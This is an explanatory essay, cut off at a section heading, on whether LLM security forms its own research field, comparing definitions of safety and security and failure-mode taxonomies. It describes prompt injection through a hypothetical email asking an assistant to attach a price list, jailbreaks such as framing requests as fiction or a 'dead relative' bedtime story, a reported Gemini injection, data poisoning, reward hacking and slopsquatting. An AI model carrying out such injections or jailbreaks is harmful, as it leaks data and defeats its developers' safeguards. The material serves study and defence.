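# Is the security and privacy of large language models a research field of its own?

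## What is LLM security about, and what would make it a field of its own?

LLM security is the study of how large language models (LLMs) and the software around them fail in use, and how to address those failures. An LLM is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies connect LLMs to mailboxes, file stores and web browsers, and researchers have made the resulting applications leak data, ignore their developers' restrictions or act for someone other than their user. LLM security also covers privacy, because a model may reproduce personal details from the text it learned from, and an application may pass on documents that only its user should see.

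Since 2023 some researchers have described LLM security as a new field. *What is LLM security?*, a page in the manual for the model-testing program garak, defines it as the investigation of how LLMs fail in use, what conditions lead to those failures, and how to remedy them. Others consider LLM security a branch of adversarial machine learning, the older study of how models behave when someone manipulates their inputs or training data, or probes them for secrets. Still others consider it ordinary computer security with one new component.

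### An email assistant and its parts

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can read incoming messages, search the company's files and send replies. Bob, a customer, writes to ask when his order will arrive, and Alice, an employee, types "Reply to Bob with the information he wants." *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists a very similar request among the normal uses of such an assistant.

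The model inside the assistant processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Before the model runs, ordinary software puts a prompt in this window. The prompt usually starts with the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might say that replies should be polite and never quote internal prices. Alice's request and Bob's message follow.

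Neither of them contains the delivery date, so the software has to find it. The software turns Alice's request into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the words, compares it with the lists for her stored emails and files, and copies the closest matches into the prompt. This step is called retrieval. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an assistant that works this way, drawing on the user's mailbox or Google Drive.

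The model produces only text, so it cannot send anything by itself. The software checks that text for tool calls, such as a line that names the send function, an address and a message, and carries them out. An assistant becomes an agent when the software adds the result of each call to the prompt and runs the model again, until the job is done. Some assistants show Alice a draft and wait for her approval, while others send the reply directly.

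*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software developers, describes the whole process as a single growing text document that the user, the software and the model add to in turn. The software can add a note saying that Bob's message is for information only. But the note is just more text in the document, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the message as data rather than as an order.

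The software company Red Hat distinguishes an LLM, which takes in bytes and returns bytes, from an LLM system, which also contains components that are not AI. The term "LLM application" is slightly broader and covers the model together with the software, data, tools and users around it in deployment.

### Policies, threat models and vulnerabilities

Judging whether the assistant has failed requires a policy, meaning the stated rules on what it may do, output or disclose. Suppose the company lets it give customers their own delivery dates but forbids it to send them the internal price list. A failure mode is a specific way the assistant departs from what it should do, and it need not involve an attacker. For example, the assistant may give one customer the delivery date of another customer's order by mistake. Researchers disagree on whether that kind of failure belongs to security.

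Computer security traditionally works with three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it, so it would be broken if the price list reached Bob's inbox. Integrity means that nobody changes data or actions without authority, so Bob would break it if his message caused the assistant to confirm a discount that no one had approved. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, so a message that sent the assistant into endless searches would break it by stopping Alice from using the assistant.

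A threat model specifies the assumed attacker. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers by the property they want to violate (availability, integrity or privacy), their capabilities and access, and their knowledge of how the model learns. For email agents, *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) assumes a remote adversary who sends the victim a crafted message. Bob fits that description. He needs only Alice's address, not a password or access to the model.

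A weakness is a property of a system that could lead to a breach of its policy. It is a vulnerability if an adversary can use it to cause that breach, and an exploit is the specific input or procedure the adversary uses. The weakness in Alice's assistant is that the model may treat any text in its context window as an instruction. This is a vulnerability because the assistant can open the price list and write to Bob. The exploit would be the wording of Bob's email. *Agentic AI and Security*, following the programmer Simon Willison, lists three conditions that together put an application at risk: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Alice's assistant meets all three. If the company closed every route out, the weakness would remain, but Bob could no longer use it to get the price list.

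Jailbreaks are one of two kinds of attack that come up often in this literature. A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Alice would jailbreak the assistant if she got it to write a fraudulent email by presenting the request as a scene from a novel.

Prompt injection is text that a model takes as an instruction even though its author has no authority to give one. If Bob added a line to his email telling the assistant to attach the price list, he would be attempting prompt injection. Researchers call this form indirect because the text arrives in a document rather than from the user.

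Attacks like Bob's have worked on real products. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated one against Google's Gemini assistant. Text in the subject line of an email caused the assistant to open a web address that contained the subject line of another email in the user's inbox.

### What depends on the answer

Whether this work counts as a field affects who judges it. *Bibliometric Approximation of a Scientific Specialty* (2017) defines a specialty partly as a group of researchers who are one another's peers and potential reviewers. A paper about Bob's email might go to a machine learning reviewer, who would want to know how well the attack works across models, or to a security reviewer, who would want to know why the assistant had permission to open the price list. Authors will run different experiments depending on which reviewer they expect.

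Researchers' training follows the same lines, and so does their choice of older results to build on. Someone with a background in computer security will draw on the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program should run with no more access than its job requires. *Agentic AI and Security* applies this rule to LLMs by splitting a job into steps with limited access. Someone from machine learning is more likely to start from earlier attacks on image classifiers. NIST offers its terminology to both communities, which suggests that they don't already describe these attacks in the same words.

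Another question is who should fix a flaw. Red Hat holds that prompt injection is intrinsic to LLMs and cannot be patched like a regular vulnerability, so an application should treat the model's output as untrusted until it has been checked. On that view, most of the work falls to the application's developer. If prompt injection is instead a defect of the model, the model's developer is responsible for improving it.

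### Five tests for a field

Sociologists who study how new areas of research form distinguish units of different sizes. In an encyclopedia entry for the International Society for Knowledge Organization, Hammarfelt describes a discipline as primarily an institution that controls degrees, jobs and journals. A specialty is much smaller, with 250 to 600 authors by one estimate he cites. A research field also has a social organisation, but it can extend beyond universities. That suits LLM security, where companies and developers of software tools do part of the work. The realistic comparison is with a specialty inside computer science, since it would be unreasonable to expect university departments of LLM security.

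In *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, Krishnan (2009) lists six characteristics of a discipline: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge, theories and concepts that organise that knowledge, a terminology, research methods, and an institutional presence through taught subjects, departments and professional associations. He suggests that institutional presence may be the most crucial, because a discipline needs it to continue from one generation to the next. He also warns that not every discipline has all six. English literature, for example, lacks a unifying method and a stable object of research, but universities still recognise it as a discipline.

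Krishnan's list leaves out problems, which definitions of a specialty list early. Milojević and Leydesdorff (2012), in *Information Metrics (iMetrics)*, adopt a definition in which a specialty has its own problems, core of researchers, shared knowledge, vocabulary and literature. They also require its members to have much stronger ties to each other than to outsiders.

Richard Whitley's *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), in Hammarfelt's account, places fields on two axes, mutual dependence and task uncertainty. Mutual dependence measures how far researchers rely on their colleagues in their own work. Task uncertainty depends on how a field organises its ideas. Where researchers share goals, theories and methods, results are more predictable and easier to replicate, and there is less room for novelty. In LLM security, mutual dependence concerns whether researchers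 need one another's attacks, test sets and measurements, and task uncertainty concerns whether they would agree that a given defence had worked.

Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, studies how such a group forms through the case of the phage group, the biologists whose work on viruses that infect bacteria contributed to molecular biology. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out the four stages of Mullins's model. The first is the "paradigm group", scientists who have come to see a problem in a similar way but may never have spoken to one another. In the network stage, pairs and threes communicate regularly and take on students. In the cluster stage, members see themselves as a group, which has a name that outsiders also use. A cluster usually consists of at least three researchers with doctorates, and their students, at one or a few institutions.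 The group becomes a specialty once it has a regular process for training people and recruiting them into recognised roles. Harvey objects that Mullins supports the model's general validity with only a few unsystematic illustrations. The model is better evidence of what to look for than of the order in which things must happen.

Together, these accounts give five tests. Terminology is a poor test by itself, since anyone can give an old thing a new name, but a shared vocabulary can count as evidence in the test of institutions.

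| Test | Evidence for a distinct field | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Researchers study something that no neighbouring field studies, and can say where it ends | Any learned model, or any program that reads untrusted input, would serve equally well as the object |
| Problems | Questions arise from the way LLM applications work and stay open after researchers apply older results | The questions turn out to be known ones when someone restates them in older terms |
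| Methods | Researchers have developed procedures for these problems and agree on what a good result is | They import procedures unchanged, or every paper measures success in its own way |
| Cumulative results | Later papers use, correct and extend earlier ones, and findings carry over to new models | Findings expire with the model they describe, and topics change before anyone has settled them |
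| Institutions | The work has its own venues, reviewers, courses and jobs, and its authors mostly cite and work with one another | Authors publish in the venues of older fields and keep their professional home there |

A very broad definition makes it harder for LLM security to pass the test of having a distinct object of study. garak's manual defines LLM security as the union of everything in information security and everything in natural language processing. That definition includes much that others already study and doesn't identify what belongs to LLM security alone.

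Some of this evidence can be measured. Milojević and Leydesdorff asked whether the quantitative study of publications was distinct from information science in general. They took 1,221 articles on the subject from three journals, published between 2007 and 2011, and 569 other articles from one of the same journals, and compared their authors, title words and cited literature. Because even a single specialty varies from journal to journal, they checked whether the other articles differed from the three groups on the subject by more than those groups differed from one another. They found a core of researchers with a shared vocabulary and knowledge base. A similar study of LLM security would have to compare its papers with those in adversarial machine learning and systems security, because almost any specialty would look distinct from computer science as a whole.

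*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) finds that early in a field's life, its network of co-authors tends to go through a transition similar to percolation, in which scattered groups join into one large connected network. This is evidence about a community, but it would not distinguish a new field from an old one that is splitting. *Bibliometric Approximation of a Scientific Specialty* notes that specialties split when their problems grow too complex for one community to follow as a whole.

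### Human–computer interaction, a mixed result

Human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, passes some of these tests and does badly on others. In a 1987 conference speech, Brian Shackel, one of its pioneers, asked whether HCI was a discipline or merely a meeting between other disciplines. Dix, in *Human–Computer Interaction*, recalls the question and answers that HCI clearly has a community, with its own conferences and societies for some 25 years and a second generation of researchers who studied HCI as students. Dix himself came to it from mathematics.

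He is less satisfied with HCI's methods and knowledge. The field borrows most of its methods and, in his view, does too little to examine how they work in their new setting. His main example is the user test. Designers run user tests to improve a product, while researchers run them to learn something general, and published papers often confuse the two aims because the technique is the same. *The Weak Science of Human-Computer Interaction* (1991) had already objected to sparse theory, experiments that were hard to replicate and results that authors generalised too far.

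Liu, Goncalves and colleagues (2014), in *CHI 1994-2013*, looked for themes that drive research in 3,152 papers from CHI, a leading HCI conference. They grouped keywords that appeared in the same papers into themes, then measured how closely each theme held together and how strongly it connected to the others. A theme that scores high on both measures is called a "motor theme". HCI had none in either decade, while earlier studies using the same technique had found them in psychology, software engineering and stem cell research. Only 42 of the first decade's 94 top keywords were still top keywords in the second. The group's own summary, the University of Oulu's *Analysis of the CHI research community’s knowledge map*, attributes this partly to the pace of technology, which ties findings to particular devices. LLM research has the same difficulty whenever a new model replaces the one used in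 an experiment. The summary also reports that the network of keywords had grown denser, so HCI was becoming more cohesive even though it had no motor themes.

Reeves (2015), in *Locating the ‘Big Hole’ in HCI Research*, rejects the comparison. He sees no reason to judge HCI by the publishing habits of stem cell researchers, and thinks researchers should decide what counts as accumulation in their own work. He also takes up Yvonne Rogers's suggestion that HCI is an "interdiscipline", which would be expected to lack a core. I find the first objection persuasive as a warning about comparisons between distant fields, but a field still has to show that its results hold up.

 

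The suggestion about interdisciplines applies to LLM security, which draws on both machine learning and computer security. If its results fail to accumulate, the cause may be that the field is young, or that the two older fields absorb its results. Citations can help to distinguish these explanations. If the older fields absorb the results, later papers in machine learning and computer security would build on them, while later papers on LLM security would seldom do so.

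## How do researchers define LLM security, and must there be an attacker?

Whether LLM security has its own subject matter depends on what researchers include in it, and they disagree most about failures that nobody caused on purpose. If Bob asks Alice's assistant about his own order and it mistakenly gives him another customer's delivery date, he receives information he has no right to without trying to get it. A broad definition of LLM security counts this as a security failure, while a narrow one treats it as an ordinary error.

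*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) defines LLM security broadly, as the study of the "failure modes of LLMs in use", their conditions and their mitigations. The manual for the garak program uses the same words. The call for papers for LLMSEC (2025), a workshop that Leon Derczynski helped to organise, defines the subject more narrowly, as "adversarially-induced failure modes of large language models", their conditions and their mitigations.

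### Comparing the wording

Both definitions concern failure modes, and in both, what counts as a failure depends on what somebody wanted. The developers of garak describe models that do not operate as expected or desired. The LLMSEC organisers describe outputs that a model's creators, owners or users do not want, and say that listing these outputs is still an open task.

Only the broad definition includes the words "in use". This matters for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the text a model learns from. Under the broad definition, poisoned data is a condition that may lead to a failure later, when people use the model. The LLMSEC organisers omit "in use" and accept research on every stage of a model's life, starting with its training data. The workshop's definition therefore covers fewer causes than garak's but more of the model's life.

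The main difference is the term "adversarially-induced". In a longer description, the LLMSEC organisers say the field investigates how models "can, by an adversary, be made to behave in unintended and harmful ways". This description requires harm, which the broad definition does not, but it doesn't require an actual attack. A researcher who jailbreaks a model in a laboratory and reports it to the developer is not an attacker, but her work is relevant because it shows what an attacker could do.

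Elsewhere in the same call, the organisers describe attacks slightly more widely, as anything that makes an LLM behave in an unintended way that is "usable by an adversary". This can include behaviour that no adversary induced. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends a software package that does not exist. A criminal who notices this can register the name and put malware there, and programmers who follow the model's advice will install it.

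The emailed version of the call also includes the sentence "The field covers both weaknesses and vulnerabilities," preceded by a percent sign, which marks a hidden comment in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in computer science. A weakness becomes a vulnerability only when an adversary can use it, so the organisers seem to have considered a wider scope than the one they announced.

The definitions also differ in how much of the technology they cover. Derczynski and colleagues, who developed garak, include the model, the software that runs it, such as PyTorch or CUDA, and the way companies deploy it and use its output. They justify a separate field by arguing that attacks on LLMs mostly work through language, so classical knowledge of cryptography and internet protocols is not enough to stop them. This argument fits jailbreaks well but not a bug in CUDA, which has nothing to do with language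 and which an ordinary security engineer would know how to handle. Derczynski and colleagues also acknowledge that garak, which tests models by sending them prompts, does not deal with problems in the wider system, such as insufficient access controls.

Five cases show where the definitions agree:

| Case | Broad definition (garak) | Narrow definition (LLMSEC) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the assistant to write a fraudulent email by presenting it as a scene from a novel (a jailbreak) | Included | Included, with Alice as the adversary |
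| Bob's email tells the assistant to attach the price list | Included | Included, with Bob as the adversary |
| Bob asks an honest question and the assistant gives him a false delivery date | Included | Excluded, unless an adversary could cause the error or use it |
| A model produces toxic text, and nobody has stated a policy for it | Included by the wording of the definition, but excluded by the garak paper's rule that a failure needs a policy | Included only if an adversary can cause it and the text is both unintended and harmful |
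| A bug in the software that runs the model lets an outsider take over the server | Included | Unclear, because there is an adversary but the model may behave normally |

The server bug is hard to classify under the narrow definition. The LLMSEC organisers list supply chain attacks and denial of service among their topics, so they would probably accept a paper on a bug that let someone replace the model or stop it from answering. But if the intruder only used the server to send spam, the model would have behaved as intended.

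### Does the broad definition include too much?

The main problem with the broad definition is that it makes LLM security the study of everything that can go wrong with a language model. If the false delivery date is a security failure, so is any other error. Companies have long tested whether their software gives correct results, and they call this quality assurance. The definition also covers toxic and biased output, which AI safety researchers already study.

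Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, object to using "AI safety" for every kind of risk, including deliberate attacks. They argue that accidents and attacks call for different techniques, and that a vague term makes it harder to match the technique to the risk. Their argument applies equally to a definition of security that includes accidents.

One defence is that security has never been only about attackers. Derczynski and colleagues cite Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* for the view that cybersecurity aims to prevent "malice, error, and mischance". A company whose employee carelessly publishes customers' addresses has a security problem, even if no thief was involved. But that is because the addresses were confidential, whereas a wrong delivery date exposes nothing and gives nobody access to anything.

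Another defence of the broad definition is that accidents and attacks can exploit the same weakness. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. Suppose the company compensates customers for late deliveries. If Bob finds a phrase that reliably makes the assistant promise an earlier date, he can make money from the error. This is a good reason for security researchers to study errors, but only those that an adversary could cause or use, so it supports the "usable by an adversary" wording in the LLMSEC call better than the broad definition.

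### Does a failure need a policy?

Derczynski and colleagues limit their definition differently. They observe that "vulnerability" has a settled meaning in cybersecurity, while the notion of an AI vulnerability is "nebulous". They draw on Eric Wallace and colleagues, who hold that attacks arise when instructions from an application's builder, its user and its outside tools conflict. From this, they reason that an attack is possible only where someone has made the builder's intentions explicit. They later extend this to failures in general: "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". They say that getting offensive text out of a model with no policy may be "bad form" but is not a security issue.

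This rule makes sense because a tester who sees only the output can't tell whether it is a failure. The same output can be acceptable in one application and a failure in another. Insults are useful in a program that helps novelists write dialogue, but the company would not want them in a reply to Bob.

The rule doesn't resolve the objection about quality assurance, though, because a policy determines which outputs are failures but not which failures belong to security. If the company writes in its policy that delivery dates must be correct, every wrong date is a failure mode again.

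Derczynski and colleagues do not apply the rule consistently to their own results. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, to play a hostile user and try to provoke toxic replies. They ran it against seven models, in ten or twenty conversations of five turns each (the paper gives both numbers), and used an automatic classifier to identify toxic replies. The rate was 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, 17.0% for GPT-2 itself, 5.7% for an "uncensored" version of a model called Wizard and 1.0% for GPT-3.5. They state no policy for any of these models, and it is hard to see what policy on toxicity an uncensored model would break. They call these figures "benchmark results", although they argue in their discussion that ranking outputs as more or less toxic is not meaningful and that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be pointless.

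Derczynski and colleagues also say that an audit should help a company write its policy. On a more charitable reading, then, the toxicity rates describe what a model tends to do, and a tendency becomes a failure mode once a company decides that its application must not behave that way. This reading explains the experiment, but it also means that garak often measures possible failures rather than actual ones.

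#### Who writes it

The rule in the garak paper refers to what the application's builder intended. But several parties have a claim to set rules for Alice's assistant. The model's developer trained it to refuse certain requests, the company wrote the system prompt, and Alice wants her private messages to stay private. Their wishes conflict in a jailbreak, where Alice wants the model to write the fraudulent email and the developer does not.

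If only the builder's intentions count, the company can remove its security failures by deleting its policy. Bob would have no grounds for complaint if the assistant sent his address to other customers, because the company had never said it shouldn't. But Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States, a company that released a model without guardrails could be liable for the resulting harm, while a company that had followed best practice might escape liability if users had deliberately bypassed its guardrails. They add that this area of law is unsettled. Even so, it would be strange if the lack of a policy made a company more likely to be held liable and also left it with no security failure to fix.

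garak's developers have since tried another answer, which is to observe the policy rather than ask for it. In garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* (2026), a guide to a feature that they describe as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026, a policy describes how a model behaves when nobody uses an adversarial technique. One of their examples is product keys, the codes that activate paid software. If the model hands over a key in response to a plain request, then giving out keys is its policy. If it refuses the plain request but gives a key to a user who asks for it as a bedtime story from a dead relative, the technique has made a difference.

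This is a sensible control for an experiment, because it separates the effect of the attack from what the model would have done anyway, but it is a poor standard for judging failure. If an assistant told anyone who asked when other customers' orders would arrive, that would count as its policy, and Bob could get the information without any special technique. The more careless the assistant, the fewer failures a tester could find. As a remedy, the guide also lets users write a policy for how a model should behave, and a function lists the differences between two policies. The company could then check the assistant's behaviour against the intended policy, but someone would again have to write that policy.

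#### What happens when it is silent

Because no company can list everything its assistant must not do, the garak guide arranges behaviours in a tree. Each one can have the value "allowed", "not allowed" or "no stance", and a behaviour that the policy omits takes the value of the category above it. Product keys come under "Illegal", so a company that bans that category also bans product keys without mentioning them. A setting called "permissive root policy", which is on by default, appears to allow a behaviour if the policy addresses neither it nor any category above it.

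That solution only works for behaviours in the tree. garak's developers compiled the tree from attacks in the research literature and topics that alignment researchers have discussed, and they do not intend it to be exhaustive. It is unlikely to contain anything about one company's internal price list.

Even if Alice's company never wrote that the assistant must not send the company's bank password to strangers, people would infer that rule from the assistant's purpose, what a password is for, and the law. The garak paper is right that there can be no failure without some standard, but it is too strict in requiring the builder to have made that standard explicit. But if the standard can be inferred, two testers may infer different rules and disagree about whether the assistant has failed.

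### Three ways to separate safety from security

Both definitions overlap with AI safety, and researchers disagree about where AI safety begins. Qi and colleagues describe a range of positions. Amodei and colleagues, in an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, focused on accidents and treated security as a closely related field. Hendrycks and colleagues later placed many security problems inside safety. Joseph Thacker, writing from the security side in 2023, instead treated safety as a part of security.

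Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intention. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks while preserving its confidentiality, integrity and availability. They compare this with sending a message over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to check whether noise has altered the message. A checksum does not protect against an attacker, who can change the message and attach a new checksum to match. To detect such tampering, the sender uses a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key that the attacker does not have.

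Training LLMs to refuse harmful requests works rather like a checksum. Qi and colleagues report that it reduces accidental harm, although jailbreaks easily get round it. A developer who tested it only on ordinary requests would overestimate it, and a critic who tested it only with attacks might wrongly call it useless.

For chatbots, Lin and colleagues list false or toxic output and the generation of inherently harmful instructions under safety. They list jailbreaks under security because attackers use them to get past a model's filters on purpose. So the same fraudulent email can be a safety failure if the model writes it when Alice simply asks, and a security failure if she has to present it as part of a novel.

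Users' intentions can also be hard to classify. Qi and colleagues note that some people give a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in 2016. These users act deliberately but are not attackers in the usual sense.

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what needs protection. Safety means preventing harm that the system might do to the world, while security means protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. A jailbreak can involve failures of both. When a user breaks the model's guardrail, she compromises the system's integrity, which is a security failure. If she then uses the output to hurt someone, that is a safety failure.

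This helps with a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics often point out that the bomb-making instructions people trick models into giving are naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail has failed whether or not the instructions work, and that researchers should learn to protect it before more capable models make the consequences worse. Their reply depends on the guardrail being worth protecting in its own right. That is reasonable when a developer has promised it will hold, so the answer again depends on policy.

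They also connect the division to different ways of measuring risk. Let L(θ, x) be the loss, or amount of harm, when a model with parameters θ receives the input x. For safety, researchers typically try to find the θ that minimizes the average of L over the inputs people are likely to send. For security, they try to minimize the largest L that an adversary can produce, a minimax problem. Suppose the assistant reveals a confidential file in one of every million ordinary conversations, and each disclosure counts as a loss of 1. The average loss is then 0.000001, but if Bob can find the wording that triggers the disclosure, the worst-case loss is 1.

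A third division comes from a working group on benchmarks at a November 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The group's conclusions appear in the seminar's report, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* (Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues). The group classes as safety the question of whether a model will refuse to produce hate speech or explain dangerous practices. It says users commonly get round such refusals with jailbreaks and direct prompt injections. It classes as security the hijacking of a model or application to do something destructive, such as leaking or deleting information, and says attackers typically do this through indirect prompt injection.

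| Division | Safety | Security | Where a jailbreak belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention (Lin and colleagues) | Unintended harm | Intentional attacks | Security |
| What needs protection (Qi and colleagues) | The world around the system | The system itself | Security when the guardrail breaks, safety if harm follows |
| Refusal or hijacking (benchmarks group in Günnemann and colleagues) | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | Whether someone can hijack the model or application | Safety |

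A plausible reading is that the benchmarks group separates jailbreaks from injections by who loses control. In an indirect injection, a third party takes control of the application from its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user gets what she asked for. The group doesn't use the presence of an attacker to separate them, since someone who writes a jailbreak is trying to defeat the model just as much as someone who writes an injection.

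Usage varied even within the seminar. In their summary, Günnemann and colleagues ask how secure language models are when an adversary tries to make them behave incorrectly, a question that covers jailbreaks. Another working group, on the risks of LLM applications, included "accidental actors" among its sources of threats. The organisers of SeT-LLM (2026), a workshop on secure and trustworthy LLMs at the data-mining conference KDD, list jailbreaks under "Security" and keep "Alignment and Safety" as a separate topic.

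Researchers agree more about the other cases. All three divisions place Bob's injected email under security. Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both place false answers with no attacker under safety, whereas the broad definition counts them as security. A definition of LLM security that included injected emails and left out false answers with no attacker would therefore match these accounts fairly well, though jailbreaks would remain in dispute.

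The choice of words can affect what research gets done. Qi and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme explicitly excluded work on securing systems against adversaries. A proposal on jailbreaks would probably have fallen outside it, even though the Dagstuhl group calls jailbreaks a safety problem. Qi and colleagues also searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and none of those five concerned AI security. The two terms also cause difficulty in international negotiations, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*).

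### The UK institute's change of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government explained in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release of 14 February, that the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its examples were using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also gain a team on criminal misuse and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

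Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, gave further reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the change brought the institute into line with public expectations, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also cited a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security.

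The institute's stated remit became narrower, though officials presented the change as one of emphasis. According to eWeek, its stated goal at its launch in November 2023 was to "explore all the risks", beginning with social harms. In the press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Critics noticed the difference. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interpreted the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. It warned that the cyber vulnerabilities of such systems could themselves threaten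 national security.

We can learn little about LLM security as a field from the new name, because "security" here mainly means national security. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found the institute's definitions compatible with theirs, in which security means protecting an AI system and safety means preventing harm to the world outside. Under those definitions, most of the risks in the press release are safety risks. Applying the policy rule in the garak paper gives a similar result. If a model with no stated policy readily helped someone design a weapon, the institute would have good reason to investigate, but Derczynski and colleagues would not count the behavior as a failure mode.

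The institute's remit does not require an attacker either. In his letter, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come from AI models acting without human direction, as well as from malicious actors who misuse them. He gave this as a reason for the new AI Security Institute to look at future risks as well as present ones.

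## How is a failure mode studied, from its conditions to its mitigation?

Under both garak's definition and LLMSEC's, a researcher describes a failure mode, finds the conditions that lead to it and works out a mitigation. The term comes from reliability engineering, where engineers use a procedure called failure mode and effects analysis. The US military issued an early version in 1949. Engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail. A valve may stick open or shut, and these count as separate failure modes because they have different effects. For each failure mode, the engineers record the likely causes and the effects on the rest of the machine. They then rank the failure modes, usually by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are, and decide which to fix first.

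This procedure also applies when there is no attacker. A valve can stick because it has rusted or because someone has jammed it, but the failure mode is the same.

*Tutorial* (2019), an introduction to safe and reliable machine learning, argued that machine learning had no framework for reasoning about failures and should borrow one from reliability engineering. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) adapts the part-by-part method by examining each interaction between a person and an AI system. The analyst works through general lists of possible failures and asks, for example, whether the person intends to use the output as the designer meant it. In Alice's case, the designer may have meant the assistant's reply as a draft, but she sends it unread.

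### Microsoft's taxonomies

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) applied this vocabulary to attacks on machine learning. The Microsoft and Harvard University group wanted to give software developers, lawyers and policymakers common terms. The paper lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". One intentional failure is data poisoning. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers added malicious records to a medical dataset at a rate of 8%, which changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by 75% for half of the patients. One unintentional failure is reward hacking, in which a system trained to earn a reward exploits the difference between the reward its designers specified and the one they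 intended.

Accidents and misuse had already appeared together in a table of computer risks that Peter Neumann published in 1994, which *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces. The table lists "wilful system misuse" alongside program bugs and acts of God. Kumar and colleagues added the question of whether each attack violates the ordinary notion of authorised access, and they answer no for seven of the eleven attacks. For instance, someone can copy a model by sending it many queries that any customer may send. This supports the view that some attacks on models need defences beyond access control, though Kumar and colleagues were classifying attacks on machine learning in general, several years before anyone described LLM security as a field.

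The taxonomy covers failure modes and some of their conditions but no mitigations, because Kumar and colleagues hold that the right defence depends on the scenario and the threat model. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggests treating the taxonomy's intentional failure modes as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weakness types. Under this approach, a failure mode is a general type of weakness, and an analyst still has to show that a particular product has it and that an adversary can exploit it.

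Microsoft published another taxonomy, for AI agents, in April 2025. It also includes failures without an attacker, but it distinguishes security failures from safety failures by their effects. A security failure causes a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure harms users or society. The taxonomy separates failure modes that are new with agents from those that already existed in other AI systems.

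Other researchers classify failures by where they arise. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) groups fifteen of them under the model's reasoning, its input and context, and the surrounding system. If the assistant gives Bob a false delivery date, this scheme helps the company find out whether the model misread a correct record, the prompt left the record out, or a tool returned the wrong one.

### Software packages that do not exist

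Programmers usually build programs partly from packages, which are pieces of ready-made code they install from public registries such as PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package. Suppose a programmer at Alice's company asks a model for code that connects the assistant to the order database, and the model's output includes a command to install a package that nobody has published. Researchers call this package hallucination. The installation fails, and she loses a few minutes. But if a criminal has noticed the model's mistake and registered the name first, the same command succeeds and can run the criminal's code on her computer. This attack is called slopsquatting.

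Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) carried out the main study of this failure, *We Have a Package for You!*, and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. They took about half of their prompts from questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, and had a model write the rest from descriptions of popular packages. They ran 16 models on the Python prompts and 14 of those on JavaScript prompts as well, producing 576,000 code samples.

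The researchers identified the packages by looking for installation commands in the output, and by asking each model which packages its code needed and which the original task needed. A name counted as hallucinated if it was missing from the registry's list of 10 January 2024. Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) were hallucinated, including 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The commercial group contained only three models, all from OpenAI, so the comparison is weak evidence about other companies' models.

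#### What makes it more likely

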